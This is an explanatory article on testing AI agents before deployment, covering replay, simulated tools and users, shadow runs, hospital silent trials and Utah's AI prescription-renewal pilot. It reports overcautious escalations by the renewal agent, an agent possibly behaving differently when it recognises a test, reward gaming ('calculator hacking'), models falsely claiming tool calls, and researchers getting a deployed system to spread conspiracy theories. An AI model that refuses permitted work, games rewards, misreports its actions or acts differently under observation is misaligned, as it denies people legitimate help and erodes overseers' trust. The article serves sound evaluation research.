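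Across four such comparisons, including one in the airline system, live harm was 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points higher than the reruns predicted. Every difference was within the margin the researchers had set beforehand, but the reruns underestimated harm each time, which makes an agent look safer than it is.

Testers must restore the state the agent faced in the original case. In another experiment, a second agent took over the files of an agent that had been working on a task, and it broke the rules in 11.5% of these handovers. When testers started the second agent from a saved copy of the first agent's work, it broke the rules in just under 12% of runs, close to the original rate. When they started it from a clean workspace, it did so in 17.8%.

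A sandbox is easy to restore because it consists of files. The bank can restore a copy of its own database, but it cannot return a customer to the moment before she answered a question or erase a transfer from the receiving bank's records. In the airline experiment, the researchers could restart conversations only because a language model was playing the customer. To rerun a case from step three, the bank would therefore have to simulate the people in it.

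### When the model changes

Rerunning from saved states works best when a change affects the agent only occasionally. When Zhao, Xu and colleagues switched to a larger model, the new model reproduced none of the 99 recorded episodes. For such a change, their method needs similar logged cases, fresh runs from the first step, or wide bounds.

Testers can ignore the problem and keep supplying the old replies. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a "mock replay" in which a new model receives the old run's recorded tool outputs and testers check whether it reaches the same conclusion. This works reasonably well for testing how a model interprets fixed evidence, such as when it investigates a database fault. It is less suited to an agent whose actions change what it sees next. The method in the last row of the table gives some idea of the error. It keeps the rest of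 the recorded episode after a refused command, and it overstated harm by 2.3 and 2.5 percentage points.

Another option is to stop after one new step. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a model that OpenAI had not yet released write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations, then counted the misbehaviour. They later compared these forecasts with the models' behaviour in use, analysing about 1.3 million conversations in all. Across 60 pairs of model and type of misbehaviour, forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction 84% of the time.

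For GPT-5.4, however, it did no better overall than assuming each rate would match the previous model's. Its worst miss was on "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the reward used in training. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Williams and colleagues traced this and most of their other large errors to the test environment by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The replayed rates should have matched those in real use, so any gap had to come from the environment, including tools that did not behave as they do in service. They estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Any operator can run the same check before trusting a replay. If the bank cannot reproduce its current agent's record by replaying that agent's past cases, it has little reason to believe the replay's predictions for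 a new one.

### Simulated tools

To test an agent beyond one step without real actions, testers have to invent the missing replies. Ruan and colleagues introduced an early system for this, ToolEmu, in 2023. A language model reads a tool's description and writes the reply the tool might give, so an agent can "send" money without any money moving. Testers can also set up situations that would be too rare or dangerous to wait for.

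*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites Ruan and colleagues for a false-positive rate of 31.2%, where a false positive is a failure in simulation that would not have been a failure in reality. The survey also found consistently more unsafe behaviour reported in more realistic environments than in less realistic ones that test similar risks. Realism may not fully explain this difference, because the tests differ in other ways too, but the difference is a reason to distrust a good result from a crude simulator.

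*MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated tools against 50 recorded interactions with Lark, a workplace application. Simulators built from the documentation alone gave generic error messages, while the real server returned specific codes. This difference could matter a great deal for irreversible actions. For example, a real payment tool might report that the money has been sent and only the confirmation is delayed. If the simulated tool reports only that the request failed, the agent may reasonably try again.

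A simulator's accuracy depends on what testers use it to measure. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) ran 320 tasks with both real and simulated tools and counted how often models claimed to have used a tool they had never called. The rates with real and simulated tools differed by 2.2 percentage points, within the study's margin of ten. As the paper notes, this result is little evidence of accuracy on other measures. The paper also describes a model that seemed to reject 95% of corrupted tool inputs but, on closer inspection, hardly used its tools. Similarly, an agent that never reaches the payment step will look very safe in a simulation.

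*EnvSimBench* (2026) tests the simulator rather than the agent, checking whether a language model can predict what a real software environment would do next. According to the paper, earlier work on simulated tools had not defined fidelity in a measurable way.

### Faults that sandbox tests miss

In principle, a shadow evaluation exposes faults that a sandbox does not, because it uses real inputs with real timing. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this difference with new versions of a robot arm's skills, such as gripping and placing objects. They first tested each new version in isolation, then gave it the same inputs as the version in service, which was the only one controlling the arm.

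They report that sandbox tests found 60% of the detected faults and that the other 40% appeared only in shadow. Sandbox tests found every case in which a new version had become harder to recover from a failure, but none in which it retried an action too often. Their counts do not quite match the 60/40 split. For each set of runs, they list 48 detections in the sandbox and 25 more in shadow, which would make the shadow share about a third. They also mention an unspecified number of stalls that only the shadow runs caught, which may explain the difference.

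The proportion would not carry over to a bank, because the researchers planted the faults themselves and ran the whole experiment, including the supposedly live shadow runs, in a physics simulator. The result supports running both tests, since each caught faults that the other missed, but it doesn't show how many faults both tests miss.

### Simulated customers

People are harder to imitate than tools. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) noted that researchers had seldom compared simulated users directly with human ones. Two studies from 2026 have since done so on τ-bench, a widely used test in which a language model plays an airline or shop customer and an agent tries to help.

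In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, so its failure rate was roughly two-fifths lower with the most generous simulator. The simulators were polite, supplied their details before the agent asked and seldom pushed back. Only 1% of messages from the GPT-4o simulator were short, compared with 29% of those from people.

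Telling a simulator to behave more like a person did not solve this. In a small trial, Zhou and colleagues wrote instructions based on their own findings. Some habits became more human, but the overall match got worse. Their human customers were also acting, as paid volunteers following a script. Someone about to lose a house deposit may behave differently from them.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found errors in both directions. They sorted shop tasks by how often an agent succeeded with a simulated customer, then recruited people to do the same tasks. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it managed only 39.0% with people. (The first gap may be partly an accident of selection, because five failures in a row do not prove that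 a task is impossible. The second is harder to explain that way.)

Such errors can cancel out in an average. The study used equal numbers of tasks at six levels of simulated success from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50%, and the average with American participants was 45.2%. The averages differed by only 4.8 percentage points, but at a typical level the difference was about 15 points. The mismatch also varied by dialect, averaging 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with whom the agent also succeeded less often. A bank that relied on simulated customers could therefore miss errors that mainly affect one group.

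Simulation can be useful even when it is imperfect. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Brazilian bank Nubank tests the agents that help customers with their cards. The bank ran more than 16,000 simulated conversations to choose among models, then tried the chosen one on real customers. The share of sessions resolved without a request for human help rose by 8.82 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction.

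This is good evidence that simulation can pick promising candidates, although some of the paper's authors work for the simulator's vendor. It is weaker evidence about safety. The live tests measured self-service and satisfaction, and the simulator generated the response to every tool call, so it did not show what the agent's actions would have done to the bank's systems. Alcobaça and colleagues use simulation to choose which versions to test live, then make the final comparison with real customers.

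### What a simulator's errors do to a safety estimate

Suppose the agent would cause a serious error in a fraction p of real cases. The simulator reproduces a fraction s of those errors, and it also produces a false error in a fraction a of the cases that would really have gone well. The measured error rate is then

s × p + a × (1 − p)

If the true error rate is one in 1,000, the simulator reproduces half of those errors, and its false-error rate is 1%, the measured error rate would be about 1.05%. That is roughly ten times the true rate, and 95% of the reported errors would be false. Staff could read the transcripts and discard the false errors, but the remaining rate would be 0.05%, half the true rate. They couldn't find the missing errors this way because there would be no transcripts of them.

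Differences between the simulator and reality also weaken a clean result. If the simulator reproduces only a fraction s of real failures, the rule-of-three bound rises from 3/n to 3/(s × n), which is ten times as high when s is 0.1. If the simulator never produces the situation that causes the failure, s is zero and no number of clean runs gives a bound. Testers can estimate s only by comparing the simulator with real cases.

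Comparisons between two versions are more reliable, because simulated users who are too polite will usually raise both scores. This probably explains some of Nubank's success. The advantage disappears if developers tuned only one version on the simulator, since that version may have learned to handle simulated users better than real ones.

### Agents that recognise a test

All these methods assume that the agent behaves in the test as it would in service. Zhao, Xu and colleagues checked part of this assumption by telling an agent about a rule that would end an episode if the agent attempted something too risky. On the same 400 tasks, the rule ended 181 episodes when the agent knew about it and 153 when it did not. Replaying logs from the uninformed agent underestimated the share of episodes the rule would end for the informed agent by about seven percentage points. Ten episodes were harmful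 in each condition.

The effect is modest and surprising, since the agent ran into the rule more often after being told about it. The researchers cannot tell whether it was reacting to the meaning of the announcement or just to a different prompt. Either is a problem for testers. An agent that can tell a test from real work might be more or less careful in the test, and the results would not show which. Testers can use the results to predict how the agent will behave in real work only if it sees the same cues in both settings.

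Williams and colleagues found that models continuing real conversations showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely as in ordinary use, and far less often than in conventional evaluations. But an agent can still detect a test from what its tools return. If the bank's agent sends a payment in shadow and then looks up the account, it will find the balance unchanged. The bank could prevent this by ending the episode as soon as the agent decides to pay, but then it couldn't test what the agent would have done next.

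## Silent trials on live cases

Medicine has the longest published record of shadow evaluation, through silent trials. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes a major gap in the evidence on how AI products perform at the hospitals that use them. A silent trial can fill part of that gap.

The researchers first freeze the model so that all the results come from one version. They then connect it to the hospital's systems, where it receives each new patient's data at the point when it would have to answer in real use. Its output goes to a separate team or to a file that the clinicians cannot open, and the clinicians treat their patients as usual. Once the outcomes are known, the researchers compare them with the stored output.

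How long researchers must wait to check a prediction depends on the outcome. At Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, a model predicted on admission how long each heart patient would stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes six months of hidden predictions in 2024, covering 1,052 admissions. Researchers could check each prediction when the patient was discharged. Those who want to know whether an infant will need a kidney operation may have to wait much longer.

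### A model that flagged every kidney

Hydronephrosis is a swelling of the kidney that occurs when urine does not drain properly. In some infants it clears up without treatment, while others need an operation. Doctors monitor these children with repeated ultrasound scans and sometimes with painful tests that involve radiation. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model meant to identify from the ultrasound images which infants need an operation.

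Their main measure of accuracy was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen kidney that needed surgery than to a randomly chosen one that did not. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and a model that guesses has 0.5.

The AUC was 0.90 on images held back from the original archive. From August to December 2020, the researchers ran the model silently on new patients (523 kidney examinations from 150 children), and the AUC fell to 0.50. The model flagged every kidney as needing surgery. Its sensitivity, the share of kidneys needing surgery that it flagged, therefore rose from 92% to 100%, which would have looked like an improvement if reported alone. Its specificity, the share of the other kidneys that it left unflagged, fell from 69% to zero.

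The researchers suspected three causes. The new patients were younger, the balance between left and right kidneys had shifted, and the images looked different even after the same processing. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The researchers then noticed that the archived images were JPEGs, while the new ones were PNGs. When they converted the new images to JPEG, the AUC rose to 0.85, and it was still 0.84 without age and side. The file format therefore accounted for nearly all of the failure.

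The researchers measured the figure of 0.85 on the same images they had used to try out repairs, so it could be too high. They retrained the model on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial with 711 examinations from 202 children. The AUC was 0.91, which is better evidence because the images were new.

Replaying archived cases could not have revealed this fault, because the archive was all in one format. The bank could have a similar problem if its archive stores amounts in pounds and its live system sends them in pence. The payment agent would do well in replay but fail badly on the first morning of a shadow run, when its mistakes would not lose anyone money.

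Even the repaired model raised many false alarms. In the second trial, its sensitivity was 97% and its specificity 54%. It would have flagged about 73 of the 75 kidneys that needed surgery and about 290 of the 636 that did not, so four in five of its alarms would have been false.

The correct answer is also in some doubt. Kwong and colleagues classified a kidney as obstructed if the child had an operation for it, and they acknowledge that the decision to operate depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes. If a surgeon operated unnecessarily and the model had advised against it, the trial would have counted the model as wrong.

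### Chest X-rays in Greater Manchester

In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) used a shadow run to configure a system before switching it on. The system can detect 124 kinds of abnormality on a chest X-ray. Seven hospital trusts wanted it to move suspicious images up the reading queue, and had to decide which abnormalities should trigger this.

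The researchers used two groups of X-rays. The first came from 1,282 people with confirmed lung cancer and dated from 2020 to 2022. The second was 13,802 X-rays that family doctors requested in June and July 2024, which the system analysed without showing anyone the results. The researchers compared three sets of abnormalities.

| Abnormalities that give an X-ray priority | Past cancers flagged | Current X-rays flagged |
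|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| 32 | 95.9% | 21.6% |
| 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% |

A panel of clinicians chose the set of 32. By the paper's estimates, going from 18 to 32 would flag about seven more cancers among the 13,802 X-rays but also prioritize almost 1,500 more images. Going from 32 to 41 would flag about two more cancers and prioritize more than 2,200 additional images, so the panel's choice looks sensible.

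The shadow run measured only the last column of the table. Bramley and colleagues did not follow the 13,802 patients to see who had cancer. They assumed that 1% did, in line with earlier studies, and took the sensitivity from the older group. The assumed cancer rate barely affects the estimated specificity, which stays close to 79% whether the true rate is 0.5% or 2%. But the paper's most impressive figure, a negative predictive value of 99.95% (about one cancer in every 1,900 unflagged X-rays), is high largely because the disease is rare. Even if the system had flagged X-rays at random, 99% of the unflagged ones would have been free of cancer.

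The older group also contained only cancers for which the original report had noted an abnormality. The study therefore cannot show whether the system would catch cancers that radiologists overlook, the kind of disagreement where it could help most.

### How hospitals run silent trials

In a *Nature Health* review of silent trials from around the world, Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues found that researchers differed greatly in how they ran the trials and judged the tools, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Some trials reported measures of little use to clinicians, and others did not describe how the model performed in a clinical setting. No formal guidelines exist, but Melissa McCradden, a co-author of both this review and the hydronephrosis paper, leads a project to write some. She wants silent trials to become mandatory.

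The file format in the hydronephrosis trial is a good argument for her proposal, but making silent trials mandatory would achieve little if hospitals could satisfy the rule with poor ones. What hospitals were allowed to conclude from the trials would also matter. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, reviewed eighteen studies and reports on medical AI after development. They categorized studies with hidden output separately from the monitoring of systems in use, so that readers would not confuse the two. They found little evidence from live use, and much of it came from radiology.

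### Predictions and actions

The kidney and length-of-stay models only make predictions. In live use, the chest X-ray system would act only by changing the order in which radiologists read images. None of them chooses a treatment, so their results are of little help in deciding how to test an agent that does.

Predictions are easier to test this way than recommendations. Hiding a prediction doesn't change the patient's care, so the outcome shows whether the prediction was right, unless treatment intervenes. If a model predicts that a patient will deteriorate, and the doctors independently notice and prevent it, the prediction will look like a false alarm. When the model recommends treating the patient differently and the recommendation is hidden, nobody sees how that treatment would have turned out, as with the payments that the bank's staff refused.

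*Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* comes closer to testing an agent. A language model chose antibiotics for 493 past hospital admissions. The paper calls this a retrospective shadow-mode evaluation, but it was a replay because the cases were not live. The model's choices matched a set of prescribing rules more often than the clinicians' did. The paper warns against reading this as evidence of safety or clinical superiority, because the researchers did not examine patient outcomes. A doctor who departs from the rules for a good reason would also score worse than a model that always follows them.

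### Judging disagreements when the human may be wrong

Testers who treat the human decision as the correct answer cannot discover that the AI is better. They need another way to judge cases where the two disagree, and usually ask experts who do not know which decision came from the AI. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) shows that this method takes a lot of work and easily falls short.

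One study took place at a virtual urgent-care clinic in Los Angeles. Before each video visit, an AI system from the company K Health questioned the patient by chat, read the medical record and recommended prescriptions, laboratory tests and referrals. This was not a silent trial, since the physicians could see the recommendations by scrolling down. Nobody recorded how often they looked, so the physicians may have agreed with the AI in some cases because they followed its recommendations.

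In 262 of 461 visits, the physician and the AI agreed on everything. The researchers sent the other 199 visits for review, along with 85 chosen at random from the 262. At least two experienced physicians scored each case on a four-point scale from "optimal" to "potentially harmful". If their scores differed by more than one level, a third physician joined them to discuss the case.

The reviewers rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physicians' decisions optimal in 67.1%, with results weighted to represent all 461 visits. They preferred the AI in 20.8% of visits and the physician in 11.3%, and scored the two equally in the rest. For irreversible actions, potentially harmful decisions matter more than the average, and the evidence on those is weaker. The reviewers rated the AI's recommendations potentially harmful in 2.8% of visits and the physicians' decisions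 in 4.6%, with wide and overlapping margins of error.

The reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI, because those were in a fixed format and the physicians' were partly free text. K Health also paid for the study, and its employees took part in the review. These weaknesses are serious because the result depends on the reviewers' opinions, which often differed. Of the 199 disagreements, 114 needed a third reviewer.

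The final scores agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.756. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) But the reviewers had discussed the most contentious cases before recording those scores. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, three independent reviewers reached a kappa of about 0.90. They were judging diagnoses in simulated consultations, which is probably easier than judging how a doctor should manage a real patient.

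The two sides also had different information. The AI made its recommendations before the video visit, while the reviewers read the transcript and could mark the AI down for missing something the patient mentioned later. The physicians could see the patient on video, which the reviewers could not watch. The results cover only cases in which the AI was confident enough to recommend something. It withheld recommendations in 133 of the 639 visits with complete records.

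The bank could easily make its own review fairer. "Pay" and "refuse" look the same whoever chooses them, so testers could present both choices in random order. They could leave out any written reasons, since the style might identify the author. Reviewers would see only what was known when the request arrived, and would record their verdicts before discussing them. The testers should include some requests on which the agent and staff agreed, as Zeltzer and colleagues did, because the two can make the same mistake.

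Having several reviewers reduces the effect of one person's habits but doesn't correct a belief they all share. If everyone at the bank thinks a certain kind of transfer is safe, the panel will mark the agent down for refusing it. Later fraud reports can correct the panel's judgment on transfers that staff made. Zeltzer and colleagues had no such check because they did not follow up the patients.

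### Language-model agents in shadow

Recommendations to run language-model agents in shadow mode are easier to find than published results from doing so. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes shadow testing for high-risk uses in clinical and research software. It also notes that such systems are hard to freeze because providers release new models and organisations change their prompts and documents. Zhao and colleagues would return a live agent to shadow mode if it began to take more unsupported actions.

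*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports a shadow run, although the system tested was an automatic checker of an agent's output and took no actions itself. On the first day, the checker mistook repeated star ratings for a sign of fabricated content, a false alarm that would have recurred daily in live use. The developers corrected the rule, and the checker then ran for 26 days without raising an alarm. This suggests false alarms had become rare, but a checker that missed every fault would also have raised no alarms. The evidence that this checker could detect faults came from a small set of offline tests.

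*CARE* (2026) describes a way to simulate the results of a customer service agent's actions. When the agent requests a refund or cancellation, a simulated business system either carries it out in its own records, rejects it under the business's rules or reports a technical failure. If the agent tells the customer that a refund has gone through without requesting one, testers can catch the false claim because the records show no refund. The customers are also simulated, so this is not a shadow evaluation, but testers could use the same kind of simulated business system in a shadow evaluation.

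The bank could stop its agent's payments in several ways, each of which hides something.

| How the bank stops the payment | What the agent sees next | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the case when the agent decides to pay | Nothing | Later steps, such as sending the payment again by mistake |
| Gives the agent no permission to pay | An error message | How the agent behaves after a successful payment |
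| Returns a false confirmation | A payment that seems to have worked | Real rejections, delays and technical faults |

False confirmations let the test run longest, but testers have to keep them consistent. If the agent "pays" £2,000 and then checks the account, the testers can subtract £2,000 from the balance it sees. If a member of staff later makes the same payment for real, the testers must stop subtracting it, or the agent will see the money leave twice.

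Over several weeks, staff decisions also shape the records that the agent reads. If staff pay someone the agent would have refused to pay, the agent will see a familiar payee the next time. The shadow run therefore doesn't test how the agent would perform in live use, when its own decisions would shape those records.

### Effects on users, staff and workflow

*High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) explains that a laboratory can learn from a silent trial whether a system is accurate on incoming cases, works with the laboratory's data and answers quickly enough. A silent trial cannot show what people would do with the output, because it is hidden and nobody acts on it. To find out whether the system saves time, changes decisions or helps patients, the laboratory has to show the output to its pathologists.

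These effects can be large. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics where clinicians could see a language model's advice. The model made harmful recommendations in 115 cases, and 67 of those ended up in the final notes. In 118 cases, clinicians using the tool fully removed a risk present in their first notes. A silent trial could have revealed the 115 harmful recommendations, but not how many the clinicians would adopt or how many of their own errors they would correct.

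Showing people an AI's output can change their answers even when they already agree with it. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images before and after seeing an AI's diagnosis. They corrected 384 errors and replaced 46 correct diagnoses with wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the clinician's first diagnosis had matched the AI's, so comparing the two beforehand would not have revealed the risk of a wrong change.

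An agent that pays on its own has no reader to influence, but it would still change the staff's work. If it handled the routine payments, staff would spend the whole day on doubtful ones, and they might judge those better or worse than they do now, with routine payments mixed in. The bank cannot learn which from a shadow run, because staff still handle all 1,000 requests a day. Staff who know about the test may also be more careful than usual, and the human baseline would then look better than the work the agent would replace.

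### When the hidden output is right

Sometimes the hidden output will be right and the clinician wrong, and the researchers will hold information that could have protected a patient. Patients in Bramley and colleagues' shadow run received the care they would have had anyway, and in that sense the run posed no risk to patient safety, as the researchers write. But on the paper's own estimates, the chosen settings would have flagged about 132 X-rays that showed cancer, and these waited their usual turn. The researchers could not have used the results to help a particular patient, because they anonymised them and reviewed them afterwards.

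Whether researchers should pass on a warning depends on how much they know about its reliability. They know little at the start, which is why they are running the trial. In the first hydronephrosis trial, the model flagged every kidney, so its warnings contained no information. Acting on them could have subjected children who would have recovered without treatment to catheters and radioactive tracers.

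The researchers may know more later in a trial. In the bank's ten-day shadow run, the agent would have refused 300 payments that staff made, or 30 a day, and 60 of the 300 were fraudulent. Fraud reports take time to arrive, but once the bank knows that one warning in five is correct, it is hard to defend sending the next flagged payment without a phone call first.

Intervening damages the trial. A warning changes the outcome the researchers were waiting to observe, and staff who expect warnings may become less careful. If the bank called every customer whose payment the agent would have refused, it would no longer be running a shadow evaluation, and honest customers would face delays. An unreliable result could also harm later patients or customers if it led people to adopt a bad system or reject a good one.

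These objections are much weaker against a narrow exception that the researchers write down before they start. A reviewer outside the treating team could check disagreements as they arise, and intervene only if the possible harm is severe, there is still time to prevent it, and a person can confirm the problem without trusting the AI. A prescription for a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy would qualify, as would a payment of £5,000 when the customer asked for £500. The reviewer would point out the allergy or the wrong amount without revealing the AI's output. The researchers would keep the original human decision in the comparison and mark the outcome as altered.

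Yousef and colleagues call for clear policies on cases in which the pathologist and the AI disagree. A silent trial needs such a policy from the first day, and an ethics board could insist on it. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* expects ethics boards to review silent evaluations, but the Manchester study went ahead as a service evaluation, which did not require formal ethical approval. The policy should also specify when the researchers will examine the accumulated results and what results would lead them to end the trial early. Otherwise they may keep withholding the AI's warnings after they have good reason to believe them.

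## Pilots in which a person approves each action: prescription renewals in Utah

In an approval pilot, the agent can ask real people its own questions, which it cannot do in a shadow evaluation. Testers also no longer have to decide when to pass on a hidden warning, because the approver sees whatever the agent proposes. But they lose the independent human decision that a shadow evaluation gives them, because the approver sees the agent's proposal before deciding.

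Utah has been running such a pilot, in which patients can ask an AI agent to renew prescriptions for drugs they already take. The state announced it in January 2026 in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. The agent belongs to Doctronic, a company that offers a health chatbot and video visits with doctors. Renewing a prescription normally requires a licence, so Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy used a 2024 state law that lets it suspend particular rules for a company that wants to test an AI product.

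### How the agent renews a prescription

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Doctronic signed the pilot's terms in October 2025, in a document still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. The patient first proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The agent checks the photograph against her name, then searches Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions, for a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule. If it finds one, the case goes to a clinician. Otherwise the agent asks what the drug is for, whether it works, what else she takes, and whether she has side effects, allergies or new medical problems. It then either proposes a renewal or escalates the case to a physician.

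The agent may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a dose. Its list of about 190 drugs includes treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The list excludes controlled substances and injectables, but it includes blood thinners, which could cause dangerous bleeding in a patient who has developed a stomach ulcer since her last visit.

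A doctor can usually cancel a mistaken renewal before the patient collects it. Once the patient has started taking the tablets, the doctor can tell her to stop, but that won't undo any harm already done.

### Three phases

The agreement reduces the physicians' part in stages.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
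| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals, monthly |

Press reports gave a different threshold for phase one than the agreement, which sets it at 250 patients across all drugs. According to Fortune (2026), physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, and the company would then sample 10%. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which relays a report by Politico, also gives 250 prescriptions per class. The most likely explanation is that Doctronic promised more than its contract required, since Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) describes the review by class as the company's own requirement. The Office may also prescribe extra safeguards.

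The difference matters most for the riskier drugs. The formulary sorts its drugs into at least nine classes, so 250 renewals in each would total at least 2,250. If only 10 of the first 250 patients take a blood thinner and physicians find no serious error in those 10 cases, the true error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 26%. With 250 such cases, the limit would be 1.2%.

The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the agent, but it sets no pass marks, so an agreement rate of 80% would meet its terms as well as one of 99%. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) adds that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two begins, but it gives no number either. Without thresholds, officials can respond to problems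 nobody foresaw, but they can also decide what counts as success after seeing the results.

The pilot was still in phase one after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The agent had therefore not yet renewed a prescription without a physician's prior approval.

### The first five months

In May 2026 Utah published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The agent escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians thought 69% of those escalations were appropriate and the rest were overcautious. These percentages give the following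 counts per 1,000 requests.

| Agent's choice | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 655 | 65 (wanted more information) | 720 |
| Escalate | 193 | 87 (thought it overcautious) | 280 |

So in about 6.5% of all requests (0.72 × 0.09), the agent would have sent a renewal that the first physician was not ready to approve. The physician and the agent agreed in about 85% of cases overall.

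That is well below the 99.2% that Doctronic quoted when it applied. That figure came from the company's own study of 500 urgent-care visits, comparing the agent's treatment plans with those of clinicians. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports critics' objection that the study had not been peer-reviewed. Even if the figure is accurate, choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another 90 days.

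The published percentages are hard to interpret because neither Fierce Healthcare, which calls the sample small, nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. If there were 250 requests, the agent would have recommended about 180 renewals, and sampling error alone would put the agreement rate between roughly 86% and 94%. The five-month figures also come from reviews by Doctronic's own physicians, not from the independent review the Office has since started.

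The state also quoted a higher agreement rate of 97%, which is the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians found appropriate. The second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had not approved, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

Suppose that both physicians are equally strict and judge each case afresh. The first reviews 100 recommended renewals and objects to nine. The second reviews those nine, agrees with three of the objections and approves the other six renewals. If she had reviewed all 100, she would also have objected to nine, including six that the first had approved. Both physicians would then have approved only 85. The approval rate would therefore be 97% if a renewal needs one physician's approval and 85% if it needs both.

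In the same example, the two physicians agree with each other in 88 cases out of 100, and each agrees with the agent in 91. This fits the claim in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, that reviewers agreed with the agent as often as with one another. The similar rates suggest that many of the 65 objections concerned matters on which doctors differ. They do not show that the agent was right in those cases, since two doctors may both approve a renewal that harms the patient.

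About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Doctronic had assessed the cases in which its agent and the physicians disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". This evidence is reassuring, but most of it comes from the company whose product is being tested.

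### What 250 clean renewals would show

Suppose phase one ends with 250 renewals and no serious error. By the rule of three, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3/250, or 1.2%. If the agent recommends renewal for only 72% of 250 patients, and each asks for one drug, there are 180 renewals and the upper limit is 1.7%. Phase two would bring the total to 1,250 patients and could reduce the limit to about 0.24%, but by then the agent would have sent prescriptions to 1,000 patients without prior approval.

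The absence of reported incidents is weaker evidence still. During phase one, every prescription that reached a patient had passed both the agent and a physician. If the agent makes a serious error in a fraction e of renewals and the physician catches a fraction c of those errors, patients are exposed to

e × (1 − c)

If the agent makes errors in 1% of renewals and physicians catch 80% of them, two patients in 1,000 receive a harmful renewal. Without the physicians, the same agent would give harmful renewals to ten in 1,000. Harm may also take months to appear, and a patient who starts to bleed may not connect the bleeding with a renewal or report it to the state.

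To judge the agent alone, the state should look at the proposals that physicians refused. If none of those contained a serious error, the upper limit on the agent's own error rate is 3/(c × n), where c is the share of serious errors that physicians catch and n is the number of renewals. With n = 250, the limit is 1.5% if physicians catch 80% of serious errors and 6% if they catch 20%. The limit depends heavily on how carefully the physicians check, which the pilot did not measure.

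The calculation also doesn't cover people who try to trick the agent. Axios reports that security researchers got the system behind the renewal service to spread vaccine conspiracy theories. The Office replied on its pilot page that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that separate blocks prevent the agent from dispensing controlled substances. This may well be true, but an ordinary sample of patients can't confirm it because it will contain few attackers.

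The agent will also change. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it had been overcautious. That would move some of the 87 overcautious escalations into the table's top row. With a looser rule, the agent might also renew some of the 193 cases that physicians thought it was right to escalate. The Office was in no hurry for this change and called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. If Doctronic does loosen the agent, the earlier clean renewals will belong to a more cautious version, so the count should start again.

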